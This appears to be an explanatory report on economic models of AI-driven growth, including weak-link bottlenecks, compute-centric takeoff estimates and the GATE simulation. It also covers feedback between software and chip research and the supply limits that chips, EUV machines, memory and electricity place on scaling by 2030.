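Jones and Tonetti add the feedback from growth to research that static calculations leave out. In their model, output funds new ideas, the ideas improve machines, and the better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run the model with two assumptions about how quickly machines improve. One is that machines keep improving at their past rate in US private business, and the other is that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. The table shows a middle case in which machines take over ever more tasks but never quite all of them.

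| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth of machines above that of people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Economic growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Strength of feedback | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Eventual outcome | about 19% a year | infinite output before 2060 |

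If machines improve at the rate seen in private business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If they improve at the computer industry's rate, growth accelerates, but the weak links still delay the explosion by decades. This second version also starts at 4.2% growth, about twice the US trend, so its dates are better read as years after machines across the economy begin to improve as fast as in the computer industry.

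The strength of feedback in the table plays the same role as $a + r$: above one, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti connect it to the data roughly as follows:

$$\text{feedback} \approx \frac{\text{yearly improvement of people} + x/(1-\sigma)}{\text{yearly growth of output}}$$

They put the improvement of people at 0.5%, output growth at 3% and $x$ at 1.7% for private business, which gives about 0.98. An $x$ of 1.75% would raise that to one. So the scenario that continues historical patterns lies almost exactly on the line between the branches, and no estimate of past automation is accurate enough to show which side it is on.

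Whether machines can eventually do every task hardly matters for the next few decades. Jones and Tonetti also run the private-business version with 3% of tasks permanently closed to machines, and again with machines eventually doing everything. Growth ends up at about 0.5% a year in the first case and explodes in the second, but the paths look the same for 75 years, so an economy headed for an explosion can still be on the slow branch for the rest of this century.

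### The same limit inside AI research

AI research also consists of tasks, so weak links could hold back the software loop as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the task model to an AI developer with a fixed number of human researchers, $L$, and a fixed stock of chips. Capability, $\alpha$, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of research work that a unit of compute can do on those tasks. Efficiency and the stock of chips together determine $X$, the number of researchers to which the developer's AI labour is equivalent. Research output $R$ cannot exceed either of two limits:

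$$R \le \min\left\{L + X,\ \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}\right\}$$

Only the second limit depends on how capable the AI is. Suppose the developer employs 1,000 people and its chips can run the equivalent of another 1,000. Even if AI learns to do 99% of the tasks, the developer has the labour of at most 2,000 researchers, because a more capable AI only spreads the same chips over more tasks. Suppose instead that the chips can run the equivalent of a million researchers, but AI can do only half of the tasks. With $\sigma$ at 0.61, the value that Tadepalli uses for research, the people doing the other half would limit output to that of about 5,900 researchers.

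Acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if $X$ and the second limit both more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which puts the returns on efficiency at 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

The estimated returns on capability are much higher, at 3.45. The estimate is based on the length of the longest tasks that AI completes half the time, as measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. On METR's tasks, that length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software, and calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still requires people.

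Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that draw the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust finding. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year, and that uncertainty affects the result more than all the other inputs combined.

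The capability estimate could also be too high, since it assumes that the time a task takes people is a good measure of how hard it is for AI. Choosing a promising research direction may take a person an afternoon and still be beyond a system that can program for a week. On the other hand, the model rules out full automation of research, which would remove the second limit. It also leaves out the compute that experiments need. Subject to these reservations, the result means that reports of AI doing a growing share of the work inside AI companies are only part of the evidence for a self-sustaining software loop. Such reports describe capability, and figures on how much AI labour the companies' chips can supply are also needed.

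### Ways around the remaining tasks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, likewise find that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve.

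The simplest reply is that machines may eventually do everything. Weak links hold growth back only while some remain, and Jones and Tonetti themselves find that growth explodes if the last one is automated. Their candidates for work that will need people for several decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. But wages for such tasks would keep rising, and Trammell and Korinek argue that this eventually makes a machine worth buying. Permanent exceptions are therefore unlikely where the obstacle is technical, though a better machine may not replace people where customers want a person.

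The disagreement is largely about when automation will come. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones and Tonetti, because it predicts earlier automation than they do.

Firms can also redesign their work so that they no longer need a task. An online shop, for example, doesn't need anyone to dress a window or staff a till. Jones and Tonetti's model largely leaves this out, because it assumes a fixed set of tasks and represents innovation as better ways of doing them. For the car industry, they even asked ChatGPT for tasks that workers or machines performed both in 1950 and today, which excludes every task that manufacturers have since dropped. If AI makes it much cheaper to reorganise a firm, the list of essential tasks could shrink faster than we would expect from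 the record. This seems a serious gap in the evidence, though it does not apply to services like nursing, where the human task is most of what the customer pays for.

Finally, a temporary surge could still be enormous. Growth of 12% a year for 20 years would be faster than any large economy has sustained for that long, and people living through it would probably think the accelerating branch had arrived. AI could also take over tasks in sudden jumps. If a new model can do a job at a hundredth of a worker's wage on the day of its release, a firm using it gains at once instead of waiting for the machine to improve. Like the research boom that Trammell and Korinek describe, such a surge might become permanent.

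### How to tell which view is right

The two views differ on how quickly the share of work left to people will shrink, and on whether that pace will continue once the easier tasks are automated. GDP growth is a poor test of which is right, because growth paths that end very differently can look alike for decades. Fast progress on AI benchmarks is also a poor test, because it is consistent with both views.

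Researchers could measure this by listing the tasks that employers pay people to do today and recording each year how many have been automated or eliminated through redesign. The historical rate in private business is about 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, and about 4% in the computer industry. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year would require a rate of about 17%. A rate that stayed near 2% through several years of rapid AI improvement would be strong evidence for the weak-links view, while a rate above 4% that kept rising as the list got shorter would be strong evidence against it.

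AI's share of total income is a rougher check, but governments already collect the data for it. If that share rises while AI gets cheaper, AI is probably spreading to new tasks faster than falling prices reduce spending on it. A few years of increases would not be conclusive, because the income share of computers also rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, before it began a long decline.

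## Simulations of an economy that reinvests in AI

In most of the growth models above, the modeller chooses the pace of automation. Judging whether an acceleration could follow soon after 2030 requires explaining that pace. Several groups have built simulations that link investment in AI to the amount of compute it buys and the number of tasks AI can do with that compute.

### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

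Davidson (2023) set out the approach in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He asks how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them.

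The estimate is roughly a distance divided by a speed, where the distance is how much more effective compute training the more capable AI takes. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times more, but he considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. The jump in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests a gap of about 100,000-fold, while the relation between brain size and intelligence suggests about 100-fold. He considers all of this evidence weak, so the model's most important input is close to a guess.

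The speed depends on three factors:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software efficiency} \times \text{operations per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it can do about 6% of cognitive tasks. Software efficiency then doubles every 2.2 years and worldwide spending on computation doubles every three years. Each year, developers also triple the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run, until that share reaches a ceiling. Effective compute in the largest run grows about fivefold a year until then, and about 2.5-fold a year after that.

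| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, with no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, with no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with AI automating research and production | 5 |
| Median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs | 3 |

Help from AI makes the transition about 2.5 times as fast. The random draws shorten it further, partly because some of them assume that AI research is easier to automate than other work. The median run takes three years, but a tenth of the runs take less than 0.8 years and another tenth take more than 12.5. Davidson's personal estimate has the same median but gives a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

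If AI reaches the 20% mark while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, a developer can cross part of the gap by using more of the existing chips. Davidson estimates that by 2030 there will be room for only a 10- to 100-fold increase in that share. If there is no room left, crossing the gap at 2.5-fold growth would take about ten years, unless AI itself speeds up the research.

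Progress has so far been faster than Davidson assumed. 80,000 Hours estimates that effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. At that pace, a 10,000-fold gap would take less than four years to close, even without AI's help. Much of the difference comes from algorithms, for which Davidson deliberately chose a conservative figure. But the faster pace depends on growth in spending and chips that becomes hard to sustain around 2030.

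The framework assumes that enough compute would produce AI capable of all cognitive work without a fundamentally new approach. It leaves out data shortages and delays in putting AI to use, but it does include a limit from physical capital. In what Davidson calls a wild guess, unlimited AI doing every cognitive task would raise GDP only about sixfold if the stock of machines and equipment stayed the same.

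### An investor who can see the future

Davidson chose the growth rates of investment by hand, whereas in *GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, investment depends on its expected return. A planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and AI research. Part of the resulting compute goes into training, which raises the share of tasks that AI can do. The rest runs "digital workers", which produce output together with people, machines and natural resources. The planner then divides the larger output among the same four uses.

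In the model, this planner stands in for markets and governments. It chooses investment to maximise the value of present and future consumption, and in the standard version it knows exactly how AI will develop.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do roughly 50–70%. The model produces this growth even though it includes the weak links that Jones and Tonetti emphasise. Its default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so scarce human work holds output back.

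The task formula from the weak-links argument helps explain the result. With an elasticity of 0.6, automating 30% of tasks can raise output at most about 2.5-fold. That is growth of 20% a year if it happens over five years, but less than 5% a year over twenty. GATE produces very high growth because the planner spends enormous sums on automation, which makes it very fast.

In the default run, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho attribute this to the value of full automation. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. If AI captured all of those earnings, bringing full automation forward by six months would be enough to recover the $25 trillion.

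Actual investment was much smaller. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, notes that even 10% of world output would be about 50 times the investment at the time. Potlogea and Ho also consider the model's default of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

Further simulations add three frictions to make the model's results less extreme. Developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never find other work. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still passes 30% a year around full automation. Limiting the value developers capture barely changes initial investment. Adding investors' doubts reduces it from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far above anything observed.

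GATE omits some things that would slow growth and others that would speed it up. It has no robots and treats AI software as a perfect substitute for human labour in every task, including physical ones. But it also has no technological progress outside AI, and it cannot represent a fast software loop unless the whole economy grows at absurd rates. Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying the general dynamics of automation and doesn't present the model's numbers as forecasts.

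### Investors who follow revenue

Edelman, in the Epoch AI conversation with Sevilla, calls the investment model her biggest disagreement with GATE. GATE's planner weighs distant gains by their probability and invests accordingly. Real investors, she argues, cannot tell whether AI deserves billions or tens of trillions, so they extrapolate current results by only a year or two. She therefore uses the rule that yearly investment is about ten times the field's revenue.

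Under this rule, investing $25 trillion requires revenue of $2.5 trillion. The leading AI developers' annualised revenue was about $100 billion in 2026, so it would have to grow 25-fold.

| Annual growth in revenue | When $25 trillion of investment becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Tripling | around 2029 |
| Doubling | around 2031 |
| 50% | around 2034 |

GATE's planner makes this investment in 2025. Construction adds a further delay that gets longer with each tenfold expansion. The rule also can't hold indefinitely, since at $10 trillion of revenue it would require investment close to total world output.

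The effect on growth is large, since Sevilla and Edelman's path reaches 10% growth only around 2035, while GATE projects 23% in 2027. Sevilla and Edelman also sketch a build-up of the robots that would raise growth further. Companies spend $100 billion, see that it works, and then move to $1 trillion and $10 trillion within about three years. If each robot costs $100,000, the $10 trillion would buy 100 million of them. This path would produce a large robot workforce by about 2038.

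Edelman's rule also makes the slow branch much easier to reach. The planner in GATE funds years of construction before AI earns anything, because it foresees the gains. If investors follow revenue instead, a few years in which AI improves but customers don't pay much more for it could stop the expansion, even if the next generation of AI would have earned back the whole investment.

Potlogea and Ho take GATE's results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. This may be true, but investment in the model is more than a hundred times real investment, and that gap seems better explained by the model's assumptions. GATE assumes a planner who is certain that automation will work and who needs no robots, so it overestimates both how safe the investment is and how quickly it pays off.

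### Research sectors that improve one another

Better chips make it possible to run more AI researchers, which can then improve both algorithms and chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such links as a network. Progress in one research sector raises the productivity of others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. The paper uses "explosive" for any superexponential growth, even at rates far below 30% a year.

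Their condition extends $a + r > 1$ to many sectors. In a simplified example, AI does 40% of the tasks in software research and 12% of those in chip research, and no task is a bottleneck. A 1% rise in AI labour then raises research effort by 0.4% in software and 0.12% in chips.

Davidson's 2023 report estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and about five doublings of the operations per dollar of chips. So 1% more AI labour eventually improves software by $0.4 \times 1.25 = 0.5\%$ and chips by $0.12 \times 5 = 0.6\%$.

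Better software and better chips both increase AI labour, because better software reduces the compute each AI worker needs and better chips supply more compute. A 1% gain in AI labour leads to a further gain of 1.1% in the next round, then 1.21% in the round after that. Each gain is 10% larger than the one before, so progress accelerates. Software alone would multiply each gain by only 0.5, and chips alone by 0.6, so in either case the gains would shrink towards zero.

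We can write the links as a matrix. The upper row shows how much software improves after a 1% gain in software or in chips, and the lower row shows the same for chips:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the factor by which gains eventually grow from one round to the next. For two sectors it is

$$e = \frac{m_{11}+m_{22}}{2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{m_{11}-m_{22}}{2}\right)^2 + m_{12}\,m_{21}}$$

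which here gives 1.1. Growth accelerates if $e$ exceeds one.

The formula also shows that chip research and software research must each help the other for the feedback between them to raise $e$. If better software did nothing for chip research, $m_{21}$ would be zero and $e$ would fall to 0.6. Better chips would still raise software research, but the software gains would not improve chips. The strength of a network can therefore differ a great deal from the strength of its parts.

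The economic loop adds a further sector, ordinary production. Suppose AI does 5% of workers' tasks there. Then 1% more AI labour eventually raises output by about 0.05%, including the effect of firms reinvesting some of the extra output in machines. If spending on chips rises in proportion to output, this adds 0.05 to $e$. Automating 5% of chip research would add 0.25 because returns there are much higher.

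Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in a column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, that under their calibration, using AI to automate 13% of workers' tasks in every sector would be enough for growth to accelerate without limit. The simplified sum above gives about 14%. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in final production.

Growth responds weakly to automation at first and then very strongly. At 8% automation the long-run growth rate doubles, and at 13% growth becomes explosive. When $e$ is below one, the feedback multiplies growth from outside by roughly $1/(1-e)$, so an $e$ of 0.5 doubles that growth and an $e$ of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. An economy could therefore approach the threshold with only moderately faster growth, and economists would have little warning from GDP.

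In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, output becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. In the simplified sum, full automation of software research contributes 1.25 and the 5% elsewhere adds about 0.3. With that 0.3, growth would accelerate even if the returns to software research were only about 0.7, well below what the software loop would need on its own. Most of the 0.3 comes from chip research. If the returns to chip research were 1 instead of 5, the 5% elsewhere would add only 0.1.

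### What happens when human tasks become scarce

The 13% threshold and the six-year simulation both assume an elasticity of substitution of one, so the tasks left to people never hold output back.

In the two-sector example, suppose AI labour grows tenfold, the elasticity is 0.6, as in GATE, and AI still does 40% of software tasks and 12% of chip tasks. A 1% rise in AI labour then raises research effort by only 0.13% in software and 0.03% in chips. The eigenvalue falls from 1.1 to about 0.3, so an acceleration that looked self-sustaining would have stopped.

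Davidson, Halperin and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them. In the example, to keep $e$ at 1.1 while AI labour grows tenfold, AI's share of the tasks would have to rise from 40% to about 62% in software research and from 12% to about 25% in chip research. Another tenfold rise would require a similar amount of further automation. If AI labour grew tenfold every year, automation would have to be far faster than its historical pace in US private business, which is about 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year.

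Past automation also gives a reason to doubt an elasticity of one. Under that assumption, with all tasks equally important, machines would earn a share of income equal to the share of tasks they do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81% of tasks in 2023, but capital earns far less than 81% of income. Their estimate is rough, but it would have to be very wrong to close this gap. The 13% figure is therefore best read as a lower bound on how much automation an explosion would take, and the speed of automation after that point matters more.

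### How likely each loop is to accelerate

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assessed the loops separately in an earlier note for the research organisation Forethought, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* They assume that AI has already automated all the work of improving AI, then estimate the returns to research, $r$, for each loop. They don't account for regulation or other human obstacles in their probabilities.

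| Loop | Estimate of $r$ | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software: AI writes better algorithms | around 1, perhaps slightly higher | about 50% |
| Chip technology: AI designs better chips | about 4 before allowing for physical limits | about 65% |
| Chip production: AI and robots build more chip factories | above 1 | about 80% |

The software estimate draws on measurements from several fields. Research on image recognition gives an $r$ of about 1.4, computer chess 0.8 and linear programming 1.1. These figures count only improvements that let software do the same task with less computation. Including gains in ability raises the estimate, while accounting for the compute needed for experiments lowers it. One cited overall estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

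The estimate for chip technology starts at 5, the 2023 figure. It falls to 3 because thinking is only part of the effort, doubles to 6 because better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI, and then drops to 4 because the easiest improvements come first. The probability of 65% looks low next to that figure because it reflects expert warnings that today's kind of chip is approaching fundamental limits, which would make past returns a poor guide.

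For chip production, the replication argument applies to robots and factories, and any improvement in robot technology raises $r$ above one. Scarce raw materials could reverse this, although innovation has made up for such shortages in the past.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one sustained an acceleration would be 82% for the first two and 96% for all three. Their lower figures make sense because the loops could fail for the same reasons. For example, every loop would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to help little with research.

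The probabilities are a poor guide to speed. Chip production has the best chance of sustaining an acceleration, but it needs factories, equipment and robots that do not yet exist in large numbers. Software has the lowest chance, at roughly even odds, but its feedback loop could run fastest. An acceleration soon after 2030 would therefore depend heavily on software, while one that began with robots building factories might take much longer to appear.

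### Comparing the models

| Source | Main result | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | About 3 years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | A 10,000-fold gap in effective compute, with wide uncertainty |
| Potlogea and Ho, using GATE | Growth above 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks | Investors act on distant gains |
| Epoch AI, using Edelman's rule | Growth of about 10% by the mid-2030s | Investment follows revenue, which keeps growing fast |
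| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | Singularity within 6 years of automating software research | Human tasks do not become bottlenecks |
| Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill | Chances of 50%, 65% and 80% for the separate loops | Past returns to research still hold after automation |

The models share many of their inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. Davidson worked on three of them, and his 2023 estimate of the returns to chip research also underlies the Forethought judgement. GATE and the network model differ most on the software loop, which is central to one and practically absent from the other.

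### What a singularity predicts

A singularity in a model means only that growth keeps accelerating for as long as the equations hold. Its date depends on how strong the feedback is and how fast technology is already improving.

For a single loop in which AI does all the research, suppose progress is proportional to research effort. The Jones equation then gives the time to a singularity as

$$T = \frac{1}{(1 - 1/r)\,g_0}$$

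where $g_0$ is the initial growth rate, about 0.69 for technology that doubles every year.

| Returns to research $r$ | Years to singularity if technology first doubles every year | If it first doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 146 | 729 |
| 1.05 | 30 | 151 |
| 1.2 | 9 | 43 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 22 |

All eight cases meet the condition for acceleration, but only a few accelerate fast enough that people alive now would see an explosion. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues likewise note that in their own model, an economy near the threshold may take many decades to diverge.

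The last stretch before a singularity is the least informative part. With an $r$ of 1.2, technology that starts out doubling every year becomes a thousand times better after about 5.9 years and a million times better after 7.8. All further improvement, up to infinity, happens in the remaining ten months. At steady growth, a thousandfold improvement would take ten years. If progress reached a physical limit after a thousandfold improvement, the acceleration would have saved four years, and the singularity would have made no difference to the outcome. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill similarly expect any acceleration to be one part of an S-curve, which flattens as the returns to research fall.

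### Why past data cannot settle it

Modellers choose parameters so that the equations match past trends. This is a reasonable way to start a simulation, but very different equations can match the same trends.

Suppose AI does 10% of tasks and researchers want to know whether the elasticity of substitution is 1 or 0.6. They observe how output changes as AI labour grows while the set of automated tasks stays the same.

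| Rise in AI labour | Rise in output if the elasticity is 1 | If it is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.96% | 0.93% |
| 10-fold | 26% | 13% |
| 1,000-fold | 100% | 17% |

No economic statistics could be used to distinguish the two cases after a 10% rise, but after a thousandfold rise the difference between them determines whether the loop continues. The simulations that reach a singularity all pass through the range at the bottom of this table, for which nobody has data.

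The timing has a similar problem, because we can estimate only the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ from past growth. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, so that doubling the number of researchers sped up progress by only 41%, every date in the singularity table would be twice as far away. Human research teams have never grown a thousandfold in a few years, so we have no direct evidence about how much progress would speed up if AI teams grew that fast.

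Researchers can still test the early part of a simulation. GATE failed such a test within a year, because actual investment in 2025 was nowhere near the quarter of world output in its simulation. Modellers can add frictions until the near-term numbers look right, but Potlogea and Ho worry that this amounts to forcing the model to give the desired answer. It would also do little to improve the later years, because matching investment in 2025 and 2026 exactly would not show how well AI can substitute for people once it does most of the work.

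## How fast chips, power and research staff can grow

Every simulation of AI and growth needs an assumption about how quickly compute can expand. Analysts of the chip and power industries estimate this directly by counting machines, factories and power plants, and their estimates are the engineering case for a slowdown. AI has so far grown much faster than the industries that supply it because it has taken a rising share of what they produce. As that share nears 100%, AI's growth must slow to the rate at which its suppliers can grow.

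### What Epoch AI expects up to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the full report behind the forecast of a 1e29 FLOP training run, extends the trend in each input to the end of the decade.

| Input | Growth per year | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 4–5-fold | 1,000 times the largest runs of 2025 |
| Installed AI chips, by computing power | 2.3-fold | about 64 times the 2025 stock |
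| Power for frontier AI | 2.1-fold | gigawatts for the largest models |
| Electricity for AI as a whole | 1.6-fold | 1.2% of world demand |

A cluster for the largest run would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. Epoch AI considers all of these trends feasible and finds no single compelling reason for them to stop before 2030. The most likely causes of an earlier slowdown are nervous investors, tight regulation and shortages of chips or power. Epoch AI is less concerned about data, because there is enough public text to keep scaling until at least 2027 and developers can generate more training data with AI.

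Training compute can't outgrow the stock of chips for long, however. The largest runs of 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chips while they lasted. If training compute rises a thousandfold and the stock of chips 64-fold, a run of the same length in 2030 will need about 39% of the world's AI chips. Two more years at those rates would take it past 100%. The stock has recently grown faster than the 64-fold rise assumes, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, the share in 2030 would be about 10%, but chip production would have to keep up.

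### Why training runs may already be growing more slowly

The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the length of the run. Part of the fivefold yearly growth came from longer runs. Edelman, in her Epoch AI conversation with Sevilla, thinks this source of growth is ending, because a developer that waits to start a run can use better algorithms and more chips. A long run also delays the work that turns a trained model into a product.

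A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive to wait is. Suppose a developer wants a model by a fixed date and has to choose the length of the run, $L$, in years. Algorithms and the developer's stock of chips together improve at a rate $g$, and the run has to use whatever is available when it starts. The effective compute it achieves by the deadline is then proportional to

$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

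which is largest when $L = 1/g$. If algorithms and chips each improve threefold a year, $g$ is about 2.2 and the best length is about five and a half months. Edelman considers three to six months reasonable on practical grounds. (If both slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the best length would rise to about fifteen months. Longer runs would then soften the slowdown, but only once.)

Edelman estimates that growth would be 2.5-fold to threefold if training runs stopped getting longer, but this is uncertain. Sevilla remembers runs lengthening by about 30% a year, which would leave growth at nearly fourfold, while Edelman thinks they lengthened faster. Developers can postpone the slowdown by a year or two by using more of each cluster. For example, xAI trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster had between 100,000 and 200,000.

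The companies' plans also suggest slower growth. OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

### Advanced chips and the machines that make them

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures all of the world's leading AI chips. Until recently, it used its most advanced capacity mainly for mobile phone chips, so AI chip production could grow quickly by taking over existing capacity. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips now use about half of that capacity. Once that share doubles, production can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced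 kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV).

80,000 Hours estimates that even at maximum output, ASML might supply only enough machines for 20% more chips each year from 2029. If each chip also becomes 30% more efficient every year, compute grows by 56% a year ($1.2 \times 1.3 = 1.56$).

| Yearly growth in compute | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.9 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
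| 2.5-fold | 5.0 years |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years |

80,000 Hours expects that progress that used to take two years will take three to five. The range depends mostly on how much algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does. If compute growth falls from threefold to 1.5-fold a year while algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the same progress will take 2.9 years. If algorithmic improvement also falls to 1.5-fold a year, it will take 5.4 years.

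The 20% figure comes largely from a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Patel, who runs the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, expects ASML to make about 70 EUV machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300, so the total would grow about 20% a year, to about 700 by the end of the decade. If ASML then kept selling 100 a year, growth in the total would fall to about 14%. But Patel's count leaves out improvements in the machines, which now process wafers much faster than the early ones did.

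Patel also calculates how much data-centre capacity these machines could support. The chips for one gigawatt of data centres, including their memory, need about two million passes through an EUV machine. One machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it does about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt therefore takes about three and a half machines, and 700 machines could supply 200 gigawatts a year if they made only AI chips.

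American data centres are adding roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026. A tenfold rise in four years would mean growth of about 1.8-fold a year, or 2.3-fold with more efficient chips. This is an upper limit, since other countries also buy AI chips and phones need chips too. But it shows why hardware supply need not slow AI much before about 2030, as AI can still take capacity away from other products until then.

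### Why more money does not quickly bring more machines

The ASML machines needed to make the chips for a gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, and the data centre itself costs about $50 billion, so AI companies could easily afford to pay ASML more. Patel thinks production would still rise slowly. The light source comes from San Diego and another main component from Connecticut, while the German company Carl Zeiss makes most of the optics. He estimates that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, all highly specialised. More than ten thousand suppliers support these companies. ASML then assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

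His second reason is that the suppliers have not tried very hard to expand. They have lived through earlier booms and busts, and few of them believe the AI companies' forecasts of demand. Money could ease this part of the limit, because a large enough advance order might persuade them to expand, but the order would have to come years before anyone needed the machines.

ASML has missed an expansion target before. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reports that ASML planned capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, well above Patel's figure for 2026. It isn't clear whether ASML couldn't build that many or didn't have enough orders.

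Defenders of faster growth argue that if AI revenue reached trillions of dollars, TSMC could invest far more than the roughly $150 billion it has invested over the last five years. This is a good argument about the mid-2030s but a weaker one about 2030, because a new factory takes four to five years. Factory space is already tight, and Longport reports that Patel considers clean rooms the biggest bottleneck in chip manufacturing in 2026 and 2027.

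Chipmakers could also go back to older factories, which don't depend on EUV machines. Patel's interviewer notes that Nvidia's A100, made in an older generation of factories, is only about three times slower than the much newer B100 when both use the same number format. Patel replies that the real gap is far larger, because big models run on hundreds of chips at once and moving data between chips wastes a lot of time. Older designs need more chips, so they lose more time this way. Patel still thinks companies might use the old factories if compute became valuable enough. High prices could then bring in extra chips within a few years, though they would be expensive to run.

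### Memory chips

AI processors need very fast memory right next to them. Manufacturers make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips, and it uses three to four times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory. Patel estimates that memory accounts for about 30% of the roughly $600 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026.

High prices have already moved supply towards AI. By March 2026 the price of ordinary memory had about tripled, to around $12 a gigabyte, which adds about $100 to the cost of an iPhone. Cheaper phones have thinner margins, so the increase hurts their makers more. Patel projects that worldwide smartphone sales will fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and to 500–600 million in 2027.

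This relief is also limited, because consumer devices use only somewhat more than half of all memory. Even if people stopped buying phones and computers, the memory left for everything else would only a little more than double. After that, AI would need new memory factories, which compete with processor factories for the same EUV machines.

Replacing HBM with ordinary memory would leave an AI processor waiting for data most of the time. In the same space along the processor's edge, HBM delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second and ordinary memory at most about 0.13. Patel adds that AI companies could already offer slower, much cheaper service with the chips they have, but customers don't want it.

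### Electricity

80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if sales stay at their current level. It cites other forecasts for that year ranging from 3.5% to 8.4%. A further tenfold expansion by 2030 would bring the share to 40% or more. That would take about 500 gigawatts of generating capacity, while the US was on course to add only about 160 gigawatts between 2024 and 2028.

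AI companies can afford to pay a lot for power. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of continuous demand costs about $700 million a year. Renting a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $10 billion a year, so electricity makes up only about 7% of the bill. If electricity prices tripled, the total would rise by about 14%. Few other industries could pay that much, and it would cover power sources that are normally too expensive.

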